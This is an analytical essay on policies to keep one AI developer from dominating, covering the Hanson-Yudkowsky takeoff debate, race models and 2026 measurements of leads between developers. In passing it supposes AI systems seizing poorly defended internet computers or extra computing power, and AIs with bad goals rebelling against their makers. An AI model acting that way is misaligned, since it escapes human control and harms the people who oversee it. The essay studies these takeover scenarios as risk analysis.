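# Policy options for reducing the chance that one AI developer dominates the next major innovation

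## What is the proposal, and what worry does it answer?

When companies or states compete to build a new technology, the winner may finish slightly or overwhelmingly ahead. Some people fear an overwhelming win in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and have proposed measures to keep the competitors close together. These include letting know-how spread between developers, agreeing on common technical standards, enforcing competition law, and having rivals own shares in one another.

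The idea in this form comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In *Friendliness Factors*, a blog post of 16 November, Hanson (2008) considered several firms competing to make the next lawn mower or cell phone, and listed fifteen things that affect how much better the best firm will do than the rest. He concluded that anyone who fears that a single competitor will dominate the next very large innovation should promote whatever reduces "success variance", but that someone who cares mainly about how good the winning product is should want more variance.

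Success variance is how widely competitors' results differ in one round of innovation, especially how far the best is ahead of the rest. A lead is the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now, and a capability gap is the difference in ability between them. Dominance is a position so far ahead that rivals, and perhaps governments, can no longer constrain the leader. A frontier developer is a company or state project whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are examples.

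A lead does not always bring dominance, and how much it matters depends on how fast the technology improves. A nine-month lead is an ordinary commercial advantage if the technology improves by a third in that time, but it puts the leader 39 doublings ahead if the technology doubles in power every week.

### The debate behind the proposal

Hanson wrote the post in the first days of a long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and the comments they left on each other's. Yudkowsky expected that AI would at some point make a "fast, local increase in capability", a phrase quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He meant that one system would outgrow everything around it within weeks or hours. The mechanism is self-improvement, in which a program that can improve its own design becomes better at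 doing so.

Hanson explored this through an imaginary toolmaking company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s as part of such a plan. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought the plan failed because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

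Two days after the list of factors, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%. Hanson found the speed hardest to believe. If an AI doubles its abilities in an hour, that is far less time than one team's usual lead over another, and far less than others need to react. If growth is slower, rivals get a chance to copy or respond.

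So Hanson was recommending a remedy for a danger he thought unlikely. This is consistent, since people can disagree tenfold about how likely a danger is and still agree on what would make it more likely.

### The fifteen factors

The table groups Hanson's factors by what they affect. He stated the direction of most of them, but largely left readers to work it out for the three that concern demand.

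| Acts on | Factor | How it works | Effect on success variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Resource variance | Competitors have unequal resources | Raises |
| Resources | Cumulative advantage | Winning one round makes winning the next more likely | Raises |
| Resources | Grab it first | Seizing and defending a resource costs much less than it is worth | Raises |
| Resources | Competitor effort | Competitors work longer or spend more before anyone compares results | Raises |
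| Design problem | Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices, not many small ones | Raises |
| Design problem | Competitor count | More competitors try | Narrows the gap from best to second, widens the gap from best to average |
| Information | Info leaks | Rivals learn what the best is doing and copy it | Lowers |
| Information | Shared standards | Common designs make leaked know-how easier to use | Lowers |
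| Law and ownership | Legal barriers | Law keeps competitors from sharing standards, information or inputs | Raises |
| Law and ownership | Antitrust | Society stops a few competitors from winning too much | Lowers |
| Law and ownership | Sharing deals | Firms own stakes in each other, form a cooperative or share values | Makes variance easier to tolerate, and encourages sharing of information |
| Law and ownership | Interdependence | Firms need each other's inputs, so the winner's suppliers gain too | Lowers |
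| Demand | Niche density | Each competitor can adapt to a different niche and survive | Lowers |
| Demand | Quality sensitivity | Buyers respond strongly to small differences in quality | Raises |
| Demand | Network effects | Users want the product that others use, whatever its quality | Can hand the market to one product without making it better |

Hanson began with variance in product quality and ended with variance in success, but one can change without the other. Leaks and standards narrow differences in quality because followers copy the best design, while antitrust mostly limits what the winner may do after it wins. If the worry is that one developer will have a vastly more capable AI, a rule that caps its market share could leave that capability gap unchanged.

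Law can either reduce or increase the chance that one developer dominates. Competition authorities can limit a winner, but competition law can also make rivals wary of exchanging technical information, which Hanson would count as a legal barrier. Policy can influence leaks, standards, legal barriers, ownership and the distribution of resources much more easily than it can influence whether AI depends on a few crucial insights, which is mostly determined by the nature of the technology.

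Yudkowsky suggested additions to the list in the comments, and Hanson edited the post to include many of them. One of his examples of how an AI could "grab it first" is a system that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and can then defend them against other AIs. The addition Yudkowsky cared about most was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the concept and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

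### The argument from history

Hanson also had a reason to expect low variance without any policy. He observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time, partly because of shared standards.

The figures behind this come from the previous June. In *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), Hanson went through the cases in order. A probably tiny lineage of multicellular organisms came to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth. Early humans passed through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand individuals became the ancestors of everyone now alive. Farming was gentler: in Europe, Africa and Bali the invading farmers supplied only about 20–50% of the later population, because the locals learned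 the new techniques fast enough to survive. Industry was gentler again. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's population in 1500 and about 4% when Hanson wrote. He doubted that more than half of living people descend from the Western Europeans of 1500, and so put their relative gain at less than 2.5 times. (Half divided by 18% is nearer 2.8, which gives an idea of how rough the numbers are.)

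The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he offered three explanations:

- Fewer generations now fit into the time in which an economy or population doubles, so a head start lasting some fixed share of a doubling leaves less time for one lineage to outbreed another.
- Where groups cannot share information, a better method spreads mainly when the people who have it displace the people who do not. Better communication removes much of that pressure.
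- Groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained substantially on outsiders.

He thought the trends in communication and interdependence were fairly robust, and both reappear in the November list. He concluded that the next transition would bring moderate inequality, nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world. The two men later debated this comparison live. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* records the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs.

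Four cases give only limited support for a trend. If the four advantages had come in random order, they would have formed a steady decline one time in 24, and with only three cases it would be one time in six. The evidence is weaker than those odds suggest, because Hanson uses different measures for different cases, moving from metabolism to bottlenecks to shares of ancestry. Counting descendants is also an odd way to measure advantage. A commenter on the June figures objected that inequality of power is what matters, and Hanson granted that Western Europe had gained more in economic output than in descendants. The industrial case looks much less reassuring when measured by political control, since European empires ruled much of the world by 1900.

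There are also too few cases to isolate a cause. Generation times, communication and trade all changed together, so Hanson's claim that leaks deserve the credit is his interpretation. His forecasts from the same series have also changed. In 2008 he expected a transition of a few years at most, followed by an economy that doubles every week to every month. In a later restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition of roughly a decade and then a doubling every few months or faster. He never claimed much certainty for the series. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it broke, he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

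Yudkowsky objected that a trend is reliable only while its causes persist. Engineers thinking at human speed produced Moore's Law, the steady growth of computing power, so he argued that we shouldn't expect it to continue unchanged once far faster minds do the engineering. The same doubt applies to leakiness. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* noted that farming and industrial methods are usually easy to reverse engineer, while AI code that stays on its owner's server is extremely hard to reverse engineer. Tim Tyler, commenting on *Friendliness Factors*, thought Google's method for ranking web pages showed no sign of leaking. Someone replied that a patent described the main method, though many details remained private. AI could well follow the same pattern, with the central ideas public and the details that make them work well kept private.

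The history is a decent reason not to assume by default that a big innovation will lead to total dominance, but it is only weak evidence that leaks will prevent dominance in AI, because that depends on how AI know-how spreads.

### Dominance, bad goals and monopoly

People who worry about an AI developer pulling far ahead may fear different harms. One is dominance, in which a company or government uses its AI to gain power over everyone else. Another is a powerful AI with bad goals, which does harm no matter who built it. The mildest is ordinary monopoly, in which a single seller charges too much and improves its product too slowly, but courts and regulators can still act against it. Hanson was concerned about dominance, because he worried about a round of competition that might be the competitors' last, even though the examples of lawn mowers and cell phones suggest monopoly.

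Hanson and Yudkowsky immediately disagreed about how to distinguish dominance from bad goals. Hanson had first called an innovation "unfriendly" if one competitor severely dominates the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe what a mind ultimately wants and how it finally behaves. He wrote that a mind more powerful than every other could still be quite friendly if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. He suggested that Hanson was really asking whether AI would take off in one place or everywhere together. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence to make dominance the reason to care whether the winner is friendly. With that change, Yudkowsky accepted all the factors on the list.

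Another commenter went further, arguing that low variance does little about the problem of bad goals. This commenter saw the danger as irreversible damage, whether one winner or a whole economy of competitors drives events, and was not even sure that reducing variance would help rather than hurt. The objection seems correct for bad goals taken alone, since five evenly matched developers who all build AIs they cannot control are no safer than one. The best reply is that other strong systems might help to contain a rogue one. Hanson raised a similar idea when he asked whether fast emulations (computer copies of human brains) might find it easier to track and manage a runaway AI. But such containment works only if the other systems are themselves under control.

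Hanson gave a fuller answer on 5 December, in a post called "Friendly Projects vs. Products". Project friendliness concerns whether the race will divide people into winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. He thought that projects could join together, share information or buy stakes in each other, and that leaks and common standards would reduce inequality even if nobody planned it. He saw the main obstacle as the distrust that hampers all human cooperation. Product friendliness concerns whether the creations will cooperate with their makers or rebel. Developers have strong reasons to avoid a rebellion, so he expected failure to come mainly from people overestimating how securely a system is under control.

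When asked which of the two was his concern, Yudkowsky answered, "The second one, he said without the tiniest trace of hesitation." Hanson then said the problem was the most biased project leaders, the few who badly underrate the danger. He proposed making the evidence harder to ignore, perhaps through prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices reflect a shared estimate. Yudkowsky thought this insufficient. He said a safe AI would have to rewrite itself a billion times without changing its ultimate goals, and nobody had the mathematics for that. He argued that testing would not be enough either, because the system would later face conditions unlike those of the test. Hanson asked why developers would learn nothing about an AI's later values by testing and monitoring it as it passed through near-human levels, and slowing its development when necessary.

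If Hanson was right that the most careless leaders are the problem, narrowing the gap between developers could make it worse, because each additional project able to build a dangerous system brings another chance of a careless leader.

Yudkowsky also did not accept that dominance itself is the thing to prevent. He was willing to see a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be an AI or a federated world government. He found a future without one abhorrent, because its inhabitants would waste vast resources defending themselves and nobody could reliably stop the worst abuses. Hanson allowed that a singleton might be acceptable if people could choose what sort they got, but he feared the total war that it might take to create one.

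### When would sharing make a difference?

For anyone who wants to prevent dominance, Yudkowsky's most useful contribution was to describe when sharing would work. If the technology improves smoothly, no competitor dominates even when everyone keeps secrets, so the policy is unnecessary. If improvement is somewhat steep, a secretive leader compounds its advantage until it dominates, but a leader that shares controls too little of the total progress to do so. If improvement comes in sudden, large jumps, a single further discovery lets its owner take over, however much everyone shared beforehand. A participant could also leave the sharing arrangement and keep its own advances private while still following what the others publish.

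Sharing therefore decides the outcome only where the slope is moderately steep. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology, or molecular-scale manufacturing, probably belonged in that range, but he argued that AI has cliffs. Hanson replied that any technology can look like a winner-take-all contest once people expect others to treat it as one. He said he had not yet heard the very good additional argument needed to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than anything humans had seen before.

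Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI developers would have much to share. AI systems in 2008 varied enormously in design, and Yudkowsky argued that such different systems could barely share what they had learned. Two AIs that each form a concept of an apple, for example, store it in what amounts to different languages, so a new project will usually find it easier to learn everything afresh. Hanson thought the designs varied because the field was young. He argued that new technologies start in a wide range of styles and then converge, that commercial developers try much harder than academics to match standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can pool their improvements.

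## What decides how far the winner gets ahead?

According to Hanson's rule, as the number of competitors grows, the best one's lead over the average grows but its lead over the second best shrinks. *Friendliness Factors* does not derive either claim. Probability theory shows that the claim about the average holds very generally, while the claim about the second best depends on how common extreme results are.

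### The number of competitors

Suppose each competitor's quality is drawn independently from the same distribution. Adding a competitor raises the expected quality of the best one but doesn't change the expected average, so the expected gap between the two grows, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The second-best result is like a bar that only the winner clears, and the winner's lead is the distance past it. Extra competitors tend to raise the bar. If quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), very high results are so rare that whoever clears a higher bar usually clears it by less. With an exponential distribution, the expected lead is the same however high the bar is. With a Pareto distribution, which has a "heavy tail" of extreme results and often describes large fortunes, the expected lead grows with the bar.

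The table gives the expected values for 2, 5 and 10 competitors. The normal and exponential rows are in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. The Pareto row is in multiples of the lowest possible quality, and is based on the assumption that a competitor is a quarter as likely to reach twice a given quality as to reach that quality.

| Distribution of quality | Best minus second best (2 / 5 / 10) | Best minus average (2 / 5 / 10) |
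|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.13 / 0.67 / 0.54 | 0.56 / 1.16 / 1.54 |
| Exponential | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.28 / 1.93 |
| Pareto | 1.33 / 2.03 / 2.84 | 0.67 / 2.06 / 3.68 |

So Hanson's rule is right if quality is roughly normal, and most of the benefit comes early. Going from two competitors to five cuts the top gap by about 40%, and going from five to ten cuts it by another fifth. With exponential quality, new entrants do nothing to the top gap, and with Pareto quality they widen it. (The ratio of best to second best stays the same on average in the Pareto case, so if ratios are what matter, entry makes no difference there either.)

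These figures assume equal resources and independent luck, but neither is very realistic. If ten projects split a fixed pool of talent and computing power, each would be weaker than if only two split it. Developers who hire from the same universities and buy the same chips also share much of their luck. If three quarters of the variance in quality came from such shared causes, every gap in the normal row would halve.

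### Lumpy innovation

Which row comes closest to AI depends largely on how lumpy the innovation is, meaning how much a few crucial choices determine the result. Suppose a product can earn 100 points from 100 independent design choices, and each team gets each choice right half the time. Scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the best of five teams beats the runner-up by only about three points on average. If the 100 points come from four choices worth 25 each, the average is still 50, but the standard deviation is 25 and the expected winning margin is nearly 16 points. The top two teams tie 46% of the time, and otherwise the winner leads by at least 25 points.

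Hanson thinks that innovation nearly always looks more like the hundred small choices. He gave his evidence in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He said that citations are distributed among academic papers in much the same way in every field, and that the few most-cited papers get a fairly small share of the total. The best locomotives have also improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total improvement. He had blamed Engelbart's failure on the need for many small insights alongside the big ones, and he said this need smooths progress further. He accepted that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a lump, but he thought it fitted the lumpiness of the previous seventy years of computing.

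He also thinks people tend to expect too much concentration. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he recalled Marx and Engels's prediction that a monopolist would dominate each industry and that the monopolists would merge into a few firms running everything. Many people found this plausible then, and many still do.

The citation evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Hanson allowed, fields might differ in lumpiness "in some more fundamental sense" that citations do not capture. If so, we can't use citations to settle the dispute over whether AI is an unusually lumpy field. The locomotive evidence is better because it measures performance, but it covers only one technology.

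Critics have also replied that small steps in research can add up to a sudden jump in usefulness. None of the many improvements behind the first atomic bomb produced any explosive yield until a working bomb combined them, and the yield then went from zero to about 20 kilotons. The costs of developing general intelligence could produce a similar jump. Suppose building a general system costs $999 billion and adapting it to each job costs another $1 billion. The developer could automate almost nothing until it had spent the $999 billion, but could then automate one job after another very quickly, even if the research had advanced in small steps.

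I think this reply refutes the claim that AI's effects must be gradual, but it's less clear that we should therefore expect one developer to finish far ahead.

If rivals are three months behind on the same path, they reach the same jump three months later. The jump doesn't lengthen the lead, but it makes the leader's advantage during those three months much more valuable.

### Leads measured in time

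Suppose several teams work independently on the same breakthrough and each takes four years on average. An unfinished team has the same chance of finishing each month, however long it has already worked, so finishing times are exponentially distributed. When the first of *n* teams finishes, *n* − 1 are still working, and the expected wait for the next one is 4/(*n* − 1) years. The expected lead is therefore four years with two teams and one year with five.

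The followers may also copy the winner. If a single leak reaches all of them at once, after six months on average, it adds a rate of 2 a year to the (*n* − 1)/4 successes a year from their own research. The expected lead is then 1/((*n* − 1)/4 + 2) years. If each follower has to copy separately, perhaps by hiring away a different engineer, each adds its own copying rate and the lead is even shorter.

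| Teams | No copying | One leak reaches everyone | Each follower copies separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 months | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 4.0 months | 1.3 months |
| 10 | 5.3 months | 2.8 months | 0.6 months |

Three extra rivals shorten the lead by three years when nobody copies, but by little more than a month when a leak reaches everyone. Fast leaks therefore shorten the lead by most of the amount that a large field of competitors otherwise would. When rivals copy separately, having more of them raises the chance that one copies quickly, but the three extra rivals still shorten the lead by only four months.

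Assuming a constant monthly chance of success is convenient but odd, because it implies that a team with three years of work is no closer to success than one that started yesterday. In the model in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), what a firm has already learned instead affects how it competes. Under some conditions, the firm that is behind tries to catch up.

Accumulated work also shortens leads directly. If the four years are split into four successive stages that each take a year on average, the expected lead between two teams falls from four years to about 2.2. With 48 stages that average a month each, it falls to just under eight months. These figures assume that each stage still has a constant chance of ending and that nobody copies. Leads are therefore longer when a race depends on one breakthrough than when it takes many small steps, which is the same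 effect of lumpiness as before, measured in months instead of points.

### How a lead can grow

A four-month lead makes the leader 1.26 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, twice as capable if it doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. These ratios stay constant if the growth rate does. The leader pulls further ahead only if being ahead helps it advance faster or if growth itself speeds up.

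Economists have modelled several ways in which being ahead helps. In Piazza and Zheng (2019), *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail*, innovating costs a follower more the further its technology is behind the leader's. A lead can also discourage rivals. In some of the races in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, firms compete hard while they are nearly even, but the others drop out once one gets far enough ahead. The lead then partly determines how many firms compete, so a policy that brings in new entrants may not keep them in the race.

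The mechanism Yudkowsky proposed was accelerating growth, which he explained by comparison with a bond (Hanson and Yudkowsky). If you spend the interest each year, your total receipts grow linearly (*y* = *mt*), but if you reinvest it, your money grows exponentially, because growth is proportional to what you already have (d*y*/d*t* = *my*). He argued that humans have reinvested knowledge in this way throughout history, but with brains that stayed roughly the same. An AI that redesigns its own thinking would feed its results back into the thinking itself, which had been the one fixed part of the process.

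Yudkowsky thought a self-improving system would usually either stall or accelerate enormously. For example, an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can stall after rewriting itself once and gaining perhaps 50% in speed. He thought only a narrow range of diminishing returns would give steady growth at a pace people could follow. He also expected sudden boosts. An AI that was improving slowly might seize ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this made its search for improvements only ten times faster, it could start a chain in which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement.

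To see what this would do to a lead, take two identical projects that start four months apart and share nothing:

- If capability grows by a fixed amount each month, the leader is a third ahead when the follower has been working for a year, and only 3% ahead after ten years.
- If capability grows exponentially, the leader's ratio over the follower never changes.
- If the growth rate is proportional to the square of capability, the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. The leader is a third ahead a year before its date, five times ahead a month before, and about 18 times ahead a week before.

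No real system reaches infinity, and Yudkowsky did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations. But the equations do show that a modest lead can turn into dominance even if the follower never slows down.

Hanson replied that growth had opened new channels for further growth before, and that people can describe almost anything new as either unprecedented or another example of something familiar. He wanted to use abstractions that had already proved useful in nearby cases. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used that method to foresee human intelligence, and Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do so.

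Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it was still unable to improve itself, and said that if this happened, it would count somewhat against his view. The early generations of large language models advanced in roughly that way, through the work of human researchers and ever more hardware. That is some evidence against his view, but we can infer less from it about what happens once AI systems do much of the research on their successors.

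### Can a developer hoard its way to dominance?

Even without an intelligence explosion inside one machine, a project might pull ahead by using everyone else's discoveries and keeping its own secret. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He granted his opponents' assumption that AI would resemble the industrial revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. By "decisive strategic advantage" he meant an extreme form of dominance, in which the leader is able to take over the world, whether or not it does.

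He began with military history. Steam-powered ironclads made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that at several points in the last 300 years the strongest power could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between three years and about four months. In his toy model, every project can use all public innovations plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private innovations is ahead. It also innovates slightly faster than any other project, so its lead keeps growing, even though it produces far fewer innovations than the rest of the world combined.

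Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to speed up as much as the technology, since people would still do much of the spying. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He put the chance of a single project gaining a decisive advantage in this scenario at 30% or more.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had supplied the picture of a faster industrial revolution, replied that successful firms add to public knowledge and their own secrets by paying for access to other firms' private innovations, and that they also buy chips and energy. He argued that a project that sells nothing has less money for all of these and should fall behind competitors that trade. Kokotajlo answered that rich investors, parent companies or governments can support a project for years without revenue. Christiano agreed that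 a major nation might pull decisively ahead but doubted that a company could.

The need to trade restrains a project that keeps its products to itself. It restrains an AI developer less if the developer can sell access to a model while keeping secret how it was built, because the developer can then use the revenue to buy other people's innovations without giving away its own. Kokotajlo and Christiano both accepted that firms sell on these terms when they can.

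Kokotajlo later found a different mistake in his argument and withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 30 ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 300 a year, and the same 90 ideas put the project less than four months ahead.

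He compared two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if every project keeps all its ideas to itself. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, so the distance grows a little and the gap in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

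So the leader's advantage depends on its share of the progress it relies on. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share. He also still expected leaks to lag behind the technology, but was unsure whether this lag could outweigh the automatic shortening of leads. This is fairly encouraging for Hanson's proposal, since a larger pool of public knowledge shortens leads even when the leader uses all of it and contributes nothing.

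### The price of a narrower spread

Reducing variance makes the winner worse, as Hanson conceded. With five normally distributed competitors, the expected winner is 1.16 standard deviations above the average. If a policy halves the spread of results without changing the average, that figure falls to 0.58, measured in the original standard deviations, and the winner's expected margin over the runner-up falls from 0.67 to 0.33. If the product is a medicine or a method for making AI safe, society may care much more about the lost quality than about the narrower margin.

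Copying after the fact avoids this loss, at least within one round. If the same five competitors finish as before and every follower then copies enough to close half of its distance to the best, the winner's margin again falls to 0.33 standard deviations over the runner-up and 0.58 over the average. But the best result is still 1.16 above the old average, and the average itself has risen by 0.58. On average, each competitor's result is 0.58 better than under the policy that narrowed the spread in advance.

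Policies that Hanson lists together can therefore have different drawbacks. If every team has to follow one design before anyone knows which is best, the chance of an unusually good result is lost. Letting teams try different designs and then spreading what worked keeps that chance. This comparison assumes that teams try equally hard either way, but firms that expect others to copy them may invest less in the next round.

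### When firms choose their own risks

Firms also influence variance by choosing between a dependable line of research and a risky, unusual one. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, found conditions under which the leader picks the safe technology and the laggard, like a losing sports team with nothing left to lose, picks the risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, isolated the effect by letting competitors' choices change the variance of the gap between them but not its average movement. They found that patient competitors still play it safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. They also found a simple condition under which both take risks, so a leader will not always be cautious.

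A large lead can push the followers towards long shots, which raises the variance of the next round. In AI, a long shot might be an untested training method or a decision to skip precautions.

How much a successful gamble achieves depends on whether the follower can build on the leader's work. *Two Ways to the Top*, in which each firm chooses between a standard and a "crazy" technology, assumes that any success puts the follower ahead of the leader, however far behind it was. That is reasonable if the leader's earlier advances have leaked. If they haven't, the follower has to make the same advances itself, and one lucky success won't be enough to overtake the leader.

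Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, studied such a step-by-step race between two firms with equal, fixed research budgets. Each round, both firms choose between two research paths, one slightly more promising than the other. Firms on the same path succeed or fail together, so the gap between them can change only when they choose different paths, whose outcomes are independent.

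A leader that is far ahead has more to lose from being caught than to gain from extending its lead, so it wants to take the same research path as the laggard, while the laggard wants to take a different one. Since each firm tries to outguess the other, both choose at random, but the leader takes the better path more often than the laggard does. The laggard gives up some chance of success for a chance to catch up, and on average it falls further behind.

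The effect may be small. If the paths succeed 50% and 45% of the time, and the leader takes the better one in 60% of rounds and the laggard in 40%, the gap grows by an average of only one step per hundred rounds. (These percentages are illustrative, not solutions to Cabral's model.) If one path is much better than the other, both firms take it and the gap stops changing.

This is a problem for Hanson's advice on shared standards. If a common standard puts both firms on the same path, it removes the variance in their new results, but it also preserves the existing lead. To catch up, the laggard needs either a leak, which moves it up directly, or the freedom to try something different. Cabral warned that his result depends on there being only two competitors. He compared it to sailing, where a leading boat with one rival can copy the rival's course, but the best strategy in a larger fleet is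 much more complicated.

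## How large are the leads between AI developers now?

In the first half of 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download were roughly three to eight months behind the best models overall, depending on who measured and how. The top American developers were much closer to each other, often only weeks apart. These figures cover only models that outsiders could test, so a company could have a longer lead that nobody has measured.

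### How far behind are open-weight models?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their best models but keep the weights (trained parameters) secret. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, release open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify. The lead of closed models over open-weight ones is roughly how long the leading developers have a capability that the rest of the world lacks.

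In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading model by an average of four months since January. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. They measured the lead on each day by counting back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. This test is generous to open-weight models, because they counted one as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of many recalculations of the index from resampled scores. When they instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lead rose to six months.

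The capability gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other, so the generous test probably explains much of why the four-month figure is so short. The gap was also steady, at about 7.7 points on both 1 January and 28 May.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight and closed models on cyber skills alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did as well as closed models four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one five months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5,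 which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it used few networks and a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor cyber skills. Even so, the gap of 4 to 7 months is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

All of these measurements give the age of the closed model that a follower has just matched, not how long the follower will take to match today's leader. The two are equal only if followers keep improving at the pace the leaders did. AISI warned that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen.

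Other testers have measured how far GLM-5.2 lags. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on cyber tasks, software, science and mathematics. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Estimates for this model range from about three months to almost seven.

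| Tester | What it measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| CAISI | All fields together | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The measured lead depends on how it is calculated as well as on which test is used. Suppose the best closed model scored 150 points in August, a new one scored 153 in November, and an open-weight model scored 152 the following April. The open-weight model is eight months behind the last leader it beats, but five months behind the first leader that beats it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers a third method, fitting a smooth line to each group and measuring the distance between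 the lines. This treats both groups alike, but it hides the sudden breaks in the trend that someone worried about dominance most wants to see.

### How often does the leader change?

GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year after its release, and Epoch AI found that no model has led for as long since. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

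This count can make the race look more open than it is, because it includes cases where a developer replaces its own leading model. On Epoch's scores, first place changed four times between mid-December 2025 and late May 2026. Two of those changes were OpenAI overtaking itself. The other two were Google taking the lead on 19 February and OpenAI taking it back on 5 March. OpenAI therefore led for all but two weeks of a period of more than five months, although none of its models led for as long as two months.

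OpenAI had a small lead on 28 May, when its best model scored 159.4 points, against 156.6 for Google's, 156.2 for Anthropic's and 155.1 for Meta's. Anthropic's model came out on 16 April with a score that OpenAI had passed six weeks earlier. Differences of two or three points are within the index's margin of error, so some of the 17 changes may be noise.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

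Epoch AI found that American developers had built every leading model on its index since 2023. In data through about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. It later put GLM-5.2 about six months behind.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Arena, which evaluates AI models, ranked K3 above the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued in a report that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

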